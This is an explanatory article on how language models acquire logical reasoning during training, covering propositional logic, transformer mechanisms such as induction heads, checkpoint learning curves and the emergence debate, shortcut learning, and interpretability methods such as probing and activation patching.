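# How language models acquire logical reasoning during training, and what interpretability shows about it

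## Logical formulas, transformers and training checkpoints

A language model is a neural network that reads a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. Developers train it on a very large body of text, adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine its computations) so that the word or fragment that actually comes next gets a higher probability. Nothing in this procedure is specific to logic, but trained models can often work out whether a formula is true, or follow a string of "if this, then that" rules to its end. Researchers want to know when in training this ability appears and which parts of the network produce it. They look for those parts using mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a network's weights and internal activity what computation it performs.

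Maltoni and Ferrara (2025), in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, divide research on the mechanisms of logical reasoning into two groups. Some researchers analyze medium-sized models pretrained on general text. These models often solve only 70 to 80 per cent of the test problems, and their mechanisms have been described only fairly coarsely. Other researchers train very small models from scratch on deduction alone. These models reach near-perfect accuracy and are simple enough to trace in detail, but their mechanisms may not occur in large models.

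### Formulas and what follows from them

Propositional logic deals with whole statements and the words that join them. Its letters stand for statements that are either true or false, and it ignores everything inside a statement, such as the subject. A single letter is a formula. Anything that joins or modifies formulas with a connective is a formula too, so P and R are formulas, "not R" is one, and so is "(P and Q) → not R", where the arrow means "implies". The truth of a compound formula depends only on the truth of its parts:

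| P | Q | not P | P and Q | P or Q | P → Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | false | true | false |
| false | true | true | false | true | true |
| false | false | true | false | false | true |

The logical arrow differs from the English "if". P → Q is false only when P is true and Q is false, so a false P makes it true even if the two statements are unrelated. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Logic* gives a pair of sentences about 2004, when the American president was a Republican. "If Bob Dole is president, the president is a Republican" sounds true, and the same sentence with Al Gore sounds false, but under the arrow both are true because neither man was president. A model trained on ordinary text has presumably learned a meaning of "if" that is close to the arrow but not identical to it.

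Premises entail a conclusion when the conclusion is true in every case where all the premises are true, a case being one way of assigning true or false to the letters in the formulas. Logic in Action's *Propositional Logic*, a textbook chapter, gives the same definition in terms of counterexamples: an inference is valid if no situation makes the premises true and the conclusion false. People often confuse entailment with the arrow, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Logic* (2023) calls an error. If A and B both happen to be true, then A → B is true, but A entails B only if B is true in every case where A is true.

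A truth table shows whether one formula entails another, but its length doubles with each new letter. Rules of inference are a shorter method. The most basic is modus ponens, which lets us conclude Q from P → Q and P. It is mainly used with Horn rules, which have one or more conditions joined by "and" and a single unnegated conclusion, as in "if P and Q, then R". Given some facts and a set of Horn rules, we can find every letter that follows by applying modus ponens until it produces nothing new.

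Some conclusions can't be reached by modus ponens alone. For example, P → Q and (not Q) → P together entail Q, but modus ponens can't be applied because neither P nor not Q is given. Q can instead be proved by contradiction. If Q were false, P would be true by the second premise, and then Q would be true by the first. Good results on Horn rules therefore don't establish whether a model can handle this kind of argument.

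A syllogism draws a conclusion about categories from two premises that share a middle term, such as "all A are B, all B are C, so all A are C". The letters stand for categories, and the argument's validity depends on the word "all", which propositional logic does not analyse. The argument still has the same shape as a chain of two rules.

### One chain, worked by hand

Take four premises: A → B, B → C, C → D and D → E. Does A → E follow?

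A → E follows from the four premises A → B, B → C, C → D and D → E. If A is true, the premises give B, C, D and E in turn, so A → E is true. If A is false, A → E is true by the truth table. Checking all 32 assignments of the five letters gives the same result. Only six make all four premises true, because once one letter is true, every later letter must be too. A → E is true in all six.

If we replace C → D with C → K, the rules lead from A to B, then C, then K, and no rule begins with K. This dead end strongly suggests that A → E does not follow, and a counterexample proves it. When A, B, C and K are true and D and E are false, every premise holds (D → E holds because D is false), but A → E is false. This is the only counterexample. The six letters have 64 possible assignments, 15 of which make all the premises true, and A → E is true in 14 of those 15, so someone who checked only a few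 cases would probably get the answer wrong.

Maltoni and Ferrara built a training task on this pattern. Each problem gives the model five rules in shuffled order, written with the first twenty letters of the alphabet, and a query such as A → E to accept or reject. The chain can be one to five rules long, and some rules may be irrelevant. About 469 billion different problems are possible, far too many to memorise.

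### Four abilities under one name

"Logical reasoning" covers at least four abilities, and a test of one is not a test of the others.

Evaluating a formula means computing its truth value from the given truth values of its variables. If P is true and Q and R are false, "P and Q" is false and "not R" is true, so "(P and Q) → not R" is true. Evaluation starts inside the brackets and works outwards, and it doesn't require inferring anything from a premise.

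Applying one rule is modus ponens. A language model can do this by finding the right rule in the prompt and copying its right-hand side, without using truth values.

Besides applying each rule, a model that chains several rules has to store each intermediate result, use it to pick the next rule, and detect when the chain has ended. Some evidence suggests that these additional steps can fail even when the individual ones succeed. *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of multi-step reasoning by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), describes tests in which Llama 2 models reliably retrieved the intermediate fact needed for a two-step question but then often failed to use it. Those questions were about facts in the world, so the result applies to logic only by analogy.

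Judging validity regardless of content is a separate ability. "All birds can fly, penguins are birds, so penguins can fly" is valid, although its conclusion is false. "All dogs are animals, all poodles are animals, so all poodles are dogs" is invalid, although its conclusion is true. Someone who judges an argument by whether its conclusion is believable gets both wrong, and psychologists call this influence a content effect. Problems that use letters in place of words cannot be used to detect it, because people have no prior beliefs about their conclusions.

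### Inside a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks; in the chain task, every letter and every arrow is a token. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector at a position and adds the result back in. This running vector, called the residual stream, is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added since. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Whatever an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless some component cancels it. At the end, the model converts the last position's vector into one raw score,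 or logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and turns those scores into probabilities.

Attention heads move information between positions. From the residual stream at each position a head computes a query, a key and a value. The query encodes what the current position is to be matched against, the key is a label by which other positions can find this one, and the value is the content on offer. The head compares the query $q_i$ at position $i$ with the key $k_j$ at each position $j$ up to and including $i$, and converts the scores into weights that add up to one:

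$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad r_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, $v_j$ is the value at position $j$, and softmax makes the weights positive and sum to one. The head then multiplies $r_i$ by one more matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at position $i$. Elhage and colleagues point out that where a head reads from is separate from what it copies, so in the chain task, researchers can check whether a head attends to the right rule and, separately, whether it copies the right letter.

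The other component of a layer is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position without reading any other position. It is a natural place to combine facts that attention has already brought together, such as "P is true" and "Q is false". Elhage and colleagues left MLPs out of most of their analysis and reported much less success in understanding them. Chaining is possible without MLPs, since one of Maltoni and Ferrara's models solved the five-rule task with two layers, one head in each and no MLPs, while writing out its steps.

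A transformer needs attention to do the task. A model with no layers can only predict each token from the one before it, such as "Obama" after "Barack", so at the final token of a logic problem it has no access to the rules.

An induction head, a type of attention head that comes up constantly in this literature, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". In an earlier layer, a helper head has copied into the position of "sat" a record that the previous token was "cat". At the second "cat", the induction head's query matches that record, so the head attends to "sat" and raises its logit, and the model continues with "sat". The standard mechanism needs at least two layers because the induction head relies on the helper head's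 output. It also works on repeated sequences of random tokens, so it cannot depend on stored knowledge of which words go together. Induction heads form early in pretraining.

If a prompt contains "A → B", an induction head can produce B when A appears again by copying it from the earlier text. This gives the same answer as modus ponens, but the head would also copy B if the arrow meant "sits next to". Copying doesn't help with inferring "not A" from "A → B" and "not B", which requires working backwards from B to A and adding a negation. An induction head is a plausible part of how a model solves logic problems, but on its own it is rather weak evidence of logic.

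### Training, checkpoints and written steps

During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token in a large corpus. Post-training follows, and can include supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model further on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which they reward it for outputs that score well. A logical skill in a finished chatbot could come from either stage, and testing only the finished chatbot cannot show which.

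A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one point in training. Researchers can test it or examine its internals just as they would the final model. Olsson and colleagues saved dozens of checkpoints for each model they trained themselves, and some developers publish whole series of them.

The model's task also depends on whether it may write intermediate steps before it answers. With chain of thought, it writes out each step, in our example A → B, B → C, C → D and D → E, and then the verdict. Each step becomes part of the text it reads next, so it has to find only one rule at a time. In implicit reasoning, the model writes the verdict immediately, so it has to work through the whole chain within its layers.

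Pan and colleagues identify the number of layers as the main limit on implicit reasoning, but a model is not necessarily limited to one reasoning step per layer. It could merge A → B and B → C into A → C while merging C → D and D → E into C → E, and then merge those into A → E. This handles four rules in two rounds, and each further round doubles the number of rules the model can combine. Experiments would be needed to show whether a given model does anything like this.

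### Behaviour, readable information and causal effect

Behaviour is the easiest evidence to collect. Researchers test a series of checkpoints on a batch of problems and count the right answers, which shows when the ability appeared but not how the model gets its answers. Maltoni and Ferrara discovered this limitation by accident. In an early version of their data, the problems whose query did not follow always contained one letter more than the others. A small model learned to answer with only a 0 or 1 by counting the distinct letters. This looked like successful implicit reasoning until the researchers looked inside the model and found no induction heads. After they fixed the flaw, even a six-layer model with 150,000 training examples only memorised them, and it did about as well as guessing on new problems.

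Readable information is what researchers can decode from a model's activations. They might train a probe, a simple classifier, to tell from the residual stream whether the model has reached D, or look at which rule a head attends to. A successful probe shows that the information is present at that layer, although later layers may not use it. Probing successive checkpoints shows when the information appeared during training. Maltoni and Ferrara mention the common complaint that probing finds correlations, not causes. They describe the methods behind their account of the two-layer model as passive too, because they inspected activations without intervening on them.

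To establish a causal effect, researchers have to intervene on the model. In an ablation, they remove a component's contribution and see whether the answers get worse. In activation patching, they run the model on the intact chain and on the broken one, then insert a single activation from the broken run into the intact run. If the gap between the logits for "follows" and "does not follow" shrinks or reverses, the answer depended on something in that activation, at least for problems of this kind. It takes further work to establish what the activation carried. A null result is also hard to interpret, because another component may be doing the same job.

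Causal evidence is harder to get for larger models. Olsson and colleagues, who ran more than 50,000 head ablations, argued that induction heads account for most of a model's ability to learn from its prompt. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, medium and causal for small models with MLPs, and only correlational for large models.

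## Measuring logical ability at successive checkpoints

A learning curve plots a model's accuracy at successive checkpoints against the number of tokens it had been trained on by then. The curve is harder to interpret than to draw, because the scoring method and the choice of problems can each produce a rise in accuracy that has little to do with logic.

### Building a learning curve

Researchers usually generate the problems with a program that picks letters and rules at random, works out the right answer with a standard logic algorithm, and writes everything out as text. These exact problems almost certainly didn't appear in the model's pretraining data, whereas textbook puzzles might have. The program also controls depth, the number of rule applications that the shortest proof needs. With the rules A → B, B → C, C → D and D → E, the query A → E has depth four and the query A → C has depth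 two. If a checkpoint answers A → C correctly but fails on A → E, prompt length can't be the reason, since both prompts contain the same rules.

Accuracy means little without the chance level, the score expected from guessing. This is 50 per cent for true/false questions with equal numbers of each answer, and 20 per cent for a choice among five options. If 90 per cent of the answers are "true", a model that always writes "true" scores 90 per cent, so that becomes the baseline. Accuracy is also imprecise when measured on few problems. With 100 problems and a real accuracy of 50 per cent, the standard error is five percentage points, so a small difference between neighbouring checkpoints may be noise. Reducing the standard error to one point takes 2,500 problems.

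A model that has only been pretrained continues text and doesn't reliably follow instructions, so researchers put a few solved problems before the test problem. They then either let the model write an answer or compare the probabilities it assigns to "true" and "false". Early in training, these two methods can give very different results, because a model may assign a higher probability to the right answer but still fail to write it in the expected form.

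These measurements require checkpoints, and few developers publish many of them. *Logic Before Language* (2026), a study of whether training on formal derivations before ordinary text helps later learning, names Pythia and OLMo as suites with closely spaced checkpoints. Pythia is a family of models of different sizes trained on the same text. Each Pythia training step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so the last checkpoint, at step 143,000, comes after about 300 billion tokens. OLMo models are trained on far more text, and the checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 extend past 4.9 trillion tokens.

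*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) reports scores during ordinary pretraining on the logical deduction task from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. In this task, the model works out the order of several objects from a list of clues. Pythia's 2.8-billion-parameter model scored 0 per cent through step 10,000 (about 21 billion tokens), 24 per cent at step 50,000 (about 105 billion) and 50 per cent at the end of training.

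The early part of this curve is doubtful, although the ability appears to arrive late. The questions are multiple choice, so a model scoring below the level of guessing, near zero, was probably failing to give a usable answer. The benchmark has versions with three, five and seven objects, on which guessing would score 33, 20 and 14 per cent. A score of 24 per cent may therefore be no better than guessing, and only the final score of 50 per cent is clearly above chance. The researchers also picked this task after screening seven benchmarks for a hard one, so its late rise is poor evidence that logic in general comes late.

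### How scoring can create a jump

Suppose a model gets each step of a chain right with probability $p$, its errors are independent, and an answer counts only if all $n$ steps are right. Its accuracy on whole chains is then $p^n$.

| Accuracy per step | Five-step chain | Ten-step chain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.006 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.35 |

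Accuracy per step rises evenly from 0.5 to 0.9, while accuracy on five-step chains rises from 0.03 to 0.59. Nearly half of the five-step gain comes between the last two rows, so someone who plotted only whole-chain accuracy would conclude that the model learned to reason late and rather suddenly. The effect is stronger for ten-step chains.

The formula is a simplification because it treats errors as independent, and a model that misreads one rule may well misread the next. The question format also affects the curve. If the model only has to answer yes or no, and guesses whenever its chain breaks, its accuracy is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}p^5$, which rises from 0.52 to 0.80, so the same progress looks much less dramatic. Researchers can guard against this by reporting accuracy at each depth and, where the model writes out its steps, accuracy per step.

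### The dispute over emergent abilities

This arithmetic is central to the debate over emergent abilities. Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger ones have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reviews the evidence. One of its examples is three-digit addition, on which a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1 per cent, one with 13 billion scored 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion scored 80 per cent.

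Schaeffer and colleagues replied that such jumps come from the metric. They rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by token edit distance, which counts how many tokens of an answer need changing, and the improvement with model size looked smooth. They also generated more test problems and found that small models did better than chance even on plain accuracy, which the original tests had been too small to detect.

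Berti and colleagues doubt that the choice of metric explains these jumps in accuracy. They argue that edit distance is a strange measure of arithmetic because it counts 2724 in place of 9724 as a single error, although the answer is off by 7,000. They also point out that the smooth curves for plain accuracy use a logarithmic axis, which can hide a rise from under 10 per cent to nearly 100. Wei and colleagues had already found a few tasks, including modular arithmetic, where the jump remained even when partly correct answers earned credit.

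The objection to edit distance is weaker for logic. Each step in a proof either follows from the rules or doesn't, so accuracy per step is a meaningful score, unlike the number of correct digits. The jump in accuracy on whole chains is still real even if accuracy on single steps rises smoothly, because four correct steps out of five are of little use to anyone who needs the complete proof. The two scores measure partly different things, and accuracy per step is more useful for finding out when a model learns the underlying procedure.

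Later work complicates both positions. Sun and Wang looked at thousands of models on twelve benchmarks and found gradual, uneven curves with no sharp transitions. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 to 250 small transformers at each size on counting and addition, changing only the random seed. Berti and colleagues report that near the critical size, the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. The share of successes rose smoothly with size, so a curve drawn from one run per size could look sudden or gradual depending on the seeds. A learning curve for a large model nearly always comes from one training run, so its shape may also depend on the seed.

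Most of this evidence compares finished models of different sizes. Du and colleagues instead followed checkpoints of models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. On several tests, accuracy stayed near chance until the pretraining loss (the model's average error in predicting the next token) fell below a value that was about the same for all three sizes. On two exam-style benchmarks, the jumps remained when the researchers used continuous scores, which is decent evidence that some abrupt rises during training are real. However, the tests with clear thresholds covered exam questions and school mathematics, and logic might behave differently.

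Krakauer and colleagues think that accuracy curves can't show whether an ability is emergent. They call an ability emergent only if the network has developed a simpler internal mechanism that explains the behaviour, and finding one requires looking inside the network.

### A small model trained on formulas

Ordinary pretraining text mixes logic with everything else. *FOL-Pretrain* (Lee, Liaw and Yogatama, 2025) avoids this with a training corpus of logical formulas. The corpus is also known as FOL-Traces, where FOL stands for first-order logic, which extends propositional logic with statements about objects ("x is sunny") and the words "all" and "some". A program generated 1.5 million random formulas, simplified each one step by step, and checked every step. These formulas use only "and", "or", "not" and "implies", so they mostly test propositional logic. The synthetic training set holds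 about 3.5 billion tokens, and a further 0.8 billion come from examples that a language model wrote from known inference rules.

Each formula's complexity score is the total number of letters and connectives in it, plus its depth of nesting, plus the number of different letters. For example, "(P and Q) → not R" has three letters, three connectives, two levels of nesting and three different letters, so its score is 6 + 2 + 3 = 11.

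Lee and colleagues trained a twelve-layer, 125-million-parameter model from scratch on 9.8 billion tokens of this corpus, which amounts to more than two passes through it. At each checkpoint, they gave the model a formula followed by an equivalence sign and checked whether its next token was the correct "True" or "False".

| Complexity | Tokens to reach 70% on unseen formulas | Final accuracy, seen | Final accuracy, unseen |
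|---|---|---|---|
| Low (up to 21) | 3.2 billion | 76% | 76% |
| Medium (22–32) | 1.1 billion | 79% | 87% |
| High (33 and over) | 1.1 billion | 89% | 92% |

After half a billion tokens, accuracy had already risen from 50 per cent to over 60. The model was more accurate on longer formulas, whereas a model that evaluates formulas from the inside out should find short ones easier. Lee and colleagues inspected examples by hand and found that long formulas often contain redundant parts that reveal the answer.

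A bigger problem is that 95.3 per cent of the test formulas are true, as are 99.6 per cent of the training formulas. A program that always answered "True" would score about 95 per cent, better than the trained model in any of the three groups, so 50 per cent is the wrong baseline. The early rise probably shows the model learning that "True" or "False" comes next, as Lee and colleagues also suggest. They say the remaining difficulty is detecting false formulas. Separate curves for true and false formulas would be far more informative.

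They also tested the model's internal representations in the final layer of the last checkpoint. They took a set of true formulas, deleted one random token from each of fifty of them, and checked whether the model's vectors for intact formulas were more similar to each other than to the vectors for damaged ones. The correlation between vector similarity and this grouping was 0.68, against 0.33 for BERT, an older general-purpose model. BERT was not trained on the corpus, so the comparison favours the new model. The result concerns whether a formula is well formed, not whether it is true. Because the test covered only one layer at one checkpoint, it can't show when or where the information appeared.

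### Why model size says little about training time

Hsiao and Dutta (2025), in *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models*, compared 23 fully trained models and proposed a threshold of about 1.6 billion parameters, above which reasoning improves markedly. To test deduction, they gave each model 100 problems for each of six rules and compared its written proofs with the correct ones. The problems used invented words ("Wren is a sterpus") so that models couldn't rely on prior knowledge.

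The paper's own results don't support a general threshold for deduction. Every model scored above 95 per cent on the three simplest rules, such as inferring "P and Q" from P and Q. A model with 135 million parameters reached 68 per cent on modus ponens. The gap at 1.6 billion parameters appears only for proof by contradiction, where GPT-2 XL (1.54 billion) scored 0 per cent and a version of Stable LM 2 (1.64 billion) scored 22 per cent.

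The extra 100 million parameters are unlikely to explain this difference. The two models were trained on different text, and the Stable LM version had also been through post-training. GPT-2 XL's prompt contained three worked examples and the other model's contained eight, because GPT-2 XL can't process longer prompts. An OpenELM model with only 270 million parameters scored 11 per cent on the same rule. For proof by cases, Hsiao and Dutta place the gap between a model with 762 million parameters, which scored 0 per cent, and one with 1.1 billion, which scored 53 per cent. Yet another OpenELM model with 270 million parameters scored 41 per cent.

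Fine-tuning results weaken the claim further. After training on about 1,600 example proofs, two of the smallest models rose from 3 per cent to 42 and 46 per cent on proof by contradiction, about twice the score of the 1.6-billion-parameter model. Other small models gained nothing or got worse, so the training did not help reliably. But the two improved models show that a model can be large enough for these proofs and still fail them because it hasn't had suitable training. *Analysis of Emergence of Reasoning in Language Models*, which covers models with under three billion parameters, likewise finds that architecture and the scale and diversity of the pretraining data matter as well as size.

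Comparing finished models doesn't show when in training an ability appears, and models from different developers differ in too many ways for size to serve as a proxy for training time. The loss threshold that Du and colleagues found would link size to training time. If an ability appears at a fixed loss, a larger model trained on the same text should acquire it after fewer tokens. Testing this for logic would require checkpoints from models of several sizes in one family, which Pythia provides.

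### Right answers from shortcuts

Even with careful scoring, a rising curve can reflect improvement at something other than logic. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang et al., 2022) demonstrated this with BERT, using two ways of sampling problems made of facts and Horn rules. In rule-priority sampling, the program picks facts and rules at random and then computes which letters follow. In label-priority sampling, it first decides at random which letters will be true and then picks facts and rules that fit. Both methods produce valid problems with correct answers and differ only in how often each problem appears, so a model that applied the rules would do equally well on both.

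BERT achieved high accuracy on new problems from the sampling method used in its training, but not on problems from a second method. In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) describe this as a drop from perfect performance to chance level. They add that transformers of this kind can represent a correct solution, so the failure comes from what BERT learned in training.

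The explanation is a set of statistical cues, one of which is the number of rules in a problem. Adding a Horn rule never removes a conclusion, so when a program picks rules at random, a problem with more rules is more likely to have a true query. A model can therefore beat chance by counting rules. Maltoni and Ferrara's small model similarly counted letters, but Maltoni and Ferrara could repair their data. Zhang and colleagues argue that such cues are inherent to logical reasoning problems and can be so numerous and complicated that removing them all is very difficult.

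The weakness doesn't seem confined to BERT, which reads text in both directions. Most current language models are decoders, which read only from left to right. György and colleagues cite experiments in which decoders learned multi-digit addition or multiplication but never generalised perfectly to longer numbers. Arithmetic is a different task, so this is only indirect evidence.

György and colleagues trace the problem to what training optimises. Let $\ell(x,\theta)$ be 1 if a model with weights $\theta$ answers problem $x$ wrongly and 0 otherwise. Ordinary training aims for a low average error over problems drawn from some distribution $\mu$, while a sound reasoner needs a low worst-case error:

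$$L_\mu(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\,[\ell(x,\theta)], \qquad L^*(\theta) = \sup_x \ell(x,\theta)$$

A model that fails on one problem in a million has an excellent average-case score, $L_\mu$, and the worst possible worst-case score, $L^*$. One proposal is that researchers should aim for a good $L^*$. This seems too strict a test of whether a model has learned logic, because a model could apply the rules faithfully and still occasionally slip on a long chain of reasoning. A more practical check is to draw two learning curves for the same checkpoints, one for each sampling method. If only one curve rises, the model is probably learning a shortcut.

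### Checkpoints from unfinished runs

A checkpoint from the middle of a training run misses the final phase, when developers usually lower the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. Lowering it tends to improve the model. *EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect by comparing checkpoints taken at 20 and 40 billion tokens of a 160-billion-token run with models trained to completion on 20 and 40 billion tokens. All of them received the same brief fine-tuning before a test on easy competition mathematics.

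| Model | General language tests | Mathematics, level 1 (at least one of 16 attempts right) | Mathematics, level 2 (same scoring) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion tokens, completed | 46.4% | 17.9% | 15.1% |
| 20 billion tokens, mid-run | 46.1% | 11.4% | 12.6% |
| 40 billion tokens, completed | 49.4% | 18.0% | 14.9% |
| 40 billion tokens, mid-run | 49.1% | 9.4% | 8.7% |

The mid-run checkpoints score slightly lower than the completed models on the general tests and much lower on mathematics. A curve drawn through the checkpoints would show mathematics declining between 20 and 40 billion tokens, while the completed models stay level. These scores are low enough for noise to matter, and the test didn't measure logic. But mid-run checkpoints could easily score too low on a multi-step logic test as well, and a learning curve drawn from them might then show the ability appearing later than it does.

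In one set of completed runs, by contrast, accuracy on mathematics improved with diminishing returns as training data increased, with no late jump. Qi and colleagues trained separate one-billion-parameter models on 20 to 320 billion tokens, then gave each the same further training on mathematical text and worked problems. Accuracy by majority vote over 16 attempts rose from 8 per cent at 20 billion tokens to 15 per cent at 80 billion, and then only to 17 per cent at 320 billion.

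Training a separate model for every point takes a lot of compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses a method that needs less, with an OLMo 2 model of about 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers keep the learning rate steady through most of pretraining, copy the model at intervals, and train each copy further with a falling learning rate before comparing them. They apply this method to mathematics, but it isn't specific to that subject.

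Even when each copy is finished properly, scores can rise and fall from one checkpoint to the next. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) finds that OLMo 3 and Apertus, another open family, switch back and forth between ways of answering during pretraining. In one test, the solved examples in the prompt all have the same answer, but the new question has a different one. Some checkpoints work out the new answer and others repeat the old one, and a later checkpoint isn't always better. Across the study's tests, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 consistently generalises better at 4.5 trillion tokens than at 4.9 trillion. Apertus's scores on common benchmarks stay stable through these switches, so standard tests can miss them. An estimate of when a logical ability appears could easily be wrong if it relies on only two or three checkpoints.

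## Finding the components that carry out an inference

Researchers study a single checkpoint with methods that either record its activations or change them.

Most of the methods can be illustrated with one problem from *A Implies B* (Hong, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave pretrained models two rules, "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", and three facts: A is true, B is false and D is true. They then asked for the truth value of C. Worked examples in the prompt led the models to write a short proof before answering. The proof starts with the relevant fact, so its first letter should be A, or D if the question is about E. A model has to find the right rule and fact before it writes that letter, so the researchers examined its activations at that point. They measured the logit difference, here the logit of A minus the logit of D, which is positive when the model favours A.

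### Reading activations

Attention patterns are the easiest thing to look at. Researchers run a prompt and plot each head's attention weights as a grid. If a head at the C in the question puts most of its weight on the C in "A or B implies C", it may be finding the rule the question asks about. But the grid doesn't show what the head copies from there or whether later layers use it, and it leaves out the MLPs.

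Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, studied a two-layer model trained to decide whether any assignment of truth values makes a formula true. Attention patterns were enough to interpret the first layer but not the second, so they fitted decision trees to the second layer's behaviour. They also note that researchers still disagree about whether attention patterns are valid explanations.

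The logit lens reads the residual stream as vocabulary. Researchers take the vector from an earlier layer and convert it into logits in the way the model converts its final vector, as if the remaining layers added nothing. The output is a ranking of possible next tokens at that layer, and in our problem it might show A overtaking D about two-thirds of the way up. The same idea works for single components, because the residual stream is a sum:

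$$\mathrm{logit}(A) - \mathrm{logit}(D) \approx \sum_c (u_A - u_D)\cdot x_c$$

Here $x_c$ is what component $c$ adds at the final position, and $u_A$ and $u_D$ are the vectors the model uses to compute the two logits. The equation is approximate because the model rescales the sum before converting it to logits.

The lens misses information in any form that the final conversion doesn't pick up. For example, a head that finds the queried rule might write something like "second rule" for later heads to read, in a form that needn't resemble any word. An early layer may therefore have contributed to the inference even if the lens shows nonsense there. Conversely, the head that raises the logit of A may only be passing on a result that earlier heads computed.

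A probe can look for information in any consistent form, but researchers have to decide in advance what to look for. They collect the residual-stream vector $x$ at one layer and position for many prompts and label each prompt with a property, such as whether the queried rule comes first or second. A linear probe then estimates the probability of one label as

$$p = \sigma(w\cdot x + b)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The researchers fit $w$ and $b$ on some of the prompts and report accuracy on the rest.

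A probe can be highly accurate for trivial reasons. If the rule for C always came first, a probe could identify the queried rule from the letter in the question, before the model had looked anything up. Randomising the letters and the order of the rules removes that cue, but the model may still never use the information that the probe finds. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, built a simple network in which a probe succeeded on information that, by construction, played no part in the output. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) also point out, in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, that it is hard to separate what the model has learned from what the probe has learned. Some researchers have used probes to steer a model's output, and this intervention is better evidence than the probe's accuracy that the model uses the information.

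### Patching a single activation

Activation patching takes two prompts and needs three runs, which Zhang and Nanda (2023) set out in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. In the clean run, the model reads the original prompt and the researchers save its activations. In the corrupted run, it reads a prompt with one thing changed, here a question about E in place of C. In the patched run, it reads the corrupted prompt again, but the researchers overwrite one component's activation with the value saved from the clean run and let the later layers compute as usual. The normalised score is the share of the gap that the patch closes, where LD stands for logit difference:

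$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run (these numbers are invented). The researchers copy one head's output from the clean run into the corrupted run, and the difference rises to 2. The score is (2 − (−2)) / (3 − (−2)) = 4/5 = 0.8. A now has the higher logit, even though the question in the prompt is still about E. Repeating this for every head shows which heads matter for this change of question.

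The score can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. For example, a patched value of 4 would give 1.2. The score is also misleading when the model gets the clean prompt wrong. If the clean difference is −3 and the corrupted one is −2, a patch that moves the model from −2 to −3 scores 1 even though it pushes the model further from A. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), a study of a language model that isn't a transformer, takes the absolute value of the denominator, so the same patch scores −1.

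Counting how often a patch flips the answer would hide partial effects. In our example, a patch has to score above 0.4 to flip the answer to A, so three heads that each score 0.3 would all count as having no effect. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) also argues that the logit difference is a better measure of a patch's success than the share of flipped answers.

A patch can raise the logit difference just by damaging the model. If the damage leaves the two letters with equal logits, the difference rises from −2 to 0, and the patch scores 0.4 without restoring any reasoning. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe this weakness in *How to use and interpret activation patching* and advise checking the logits of the two answers separately.

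The choice of corrupted prompt limits what patching can find. If the corrupted prompt changes only the question and not the rules and facts before it, a model that processes text from left to right computes the same activations up to the question in both runs. A head that stores "A is true" at that stage will therefore score exactly 0, however much the answer depends on it, so researchers have to change a fact to find it.

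Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the vectors of its key tokens. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping in similar tokens. On factual questions, the peak importance measured for a group of MLP layers in GPT-2 XL was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped tokens. On a task about names, the two methods picked out different attention heads. Noise made one head that normally helps appear harmful, apparently because it disrupted the head's attention. Zhang and Nanda offer this as tentative evidence that noise pushes a model outside its normal range of activations, and they recommend swapping tokens.

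### Necessity and sufficiency

Patching a component's clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the answer. The reverse patch, from the corrupted run into the clean one, tests whether the component's normal activation is necessary. The two tests can give quite different results. Suppose the reverse patch on our head lowers the logit difference only from 3 to 1, which is 40 per cent of the gap, although the same head restored 80 per cent in the first test. A likely explanation is that a second head carries much the same information and keeps its clean activation during the reverse patch.

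Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with two components that feed a third, which alone affects the output:

| The third component needs | Clean activation into corrupted run finds | Corrupted activation into clean run finds |
|---|---|---|
| Both of the others | Only the third | All three |
| Either of the others | All three | Only the third |

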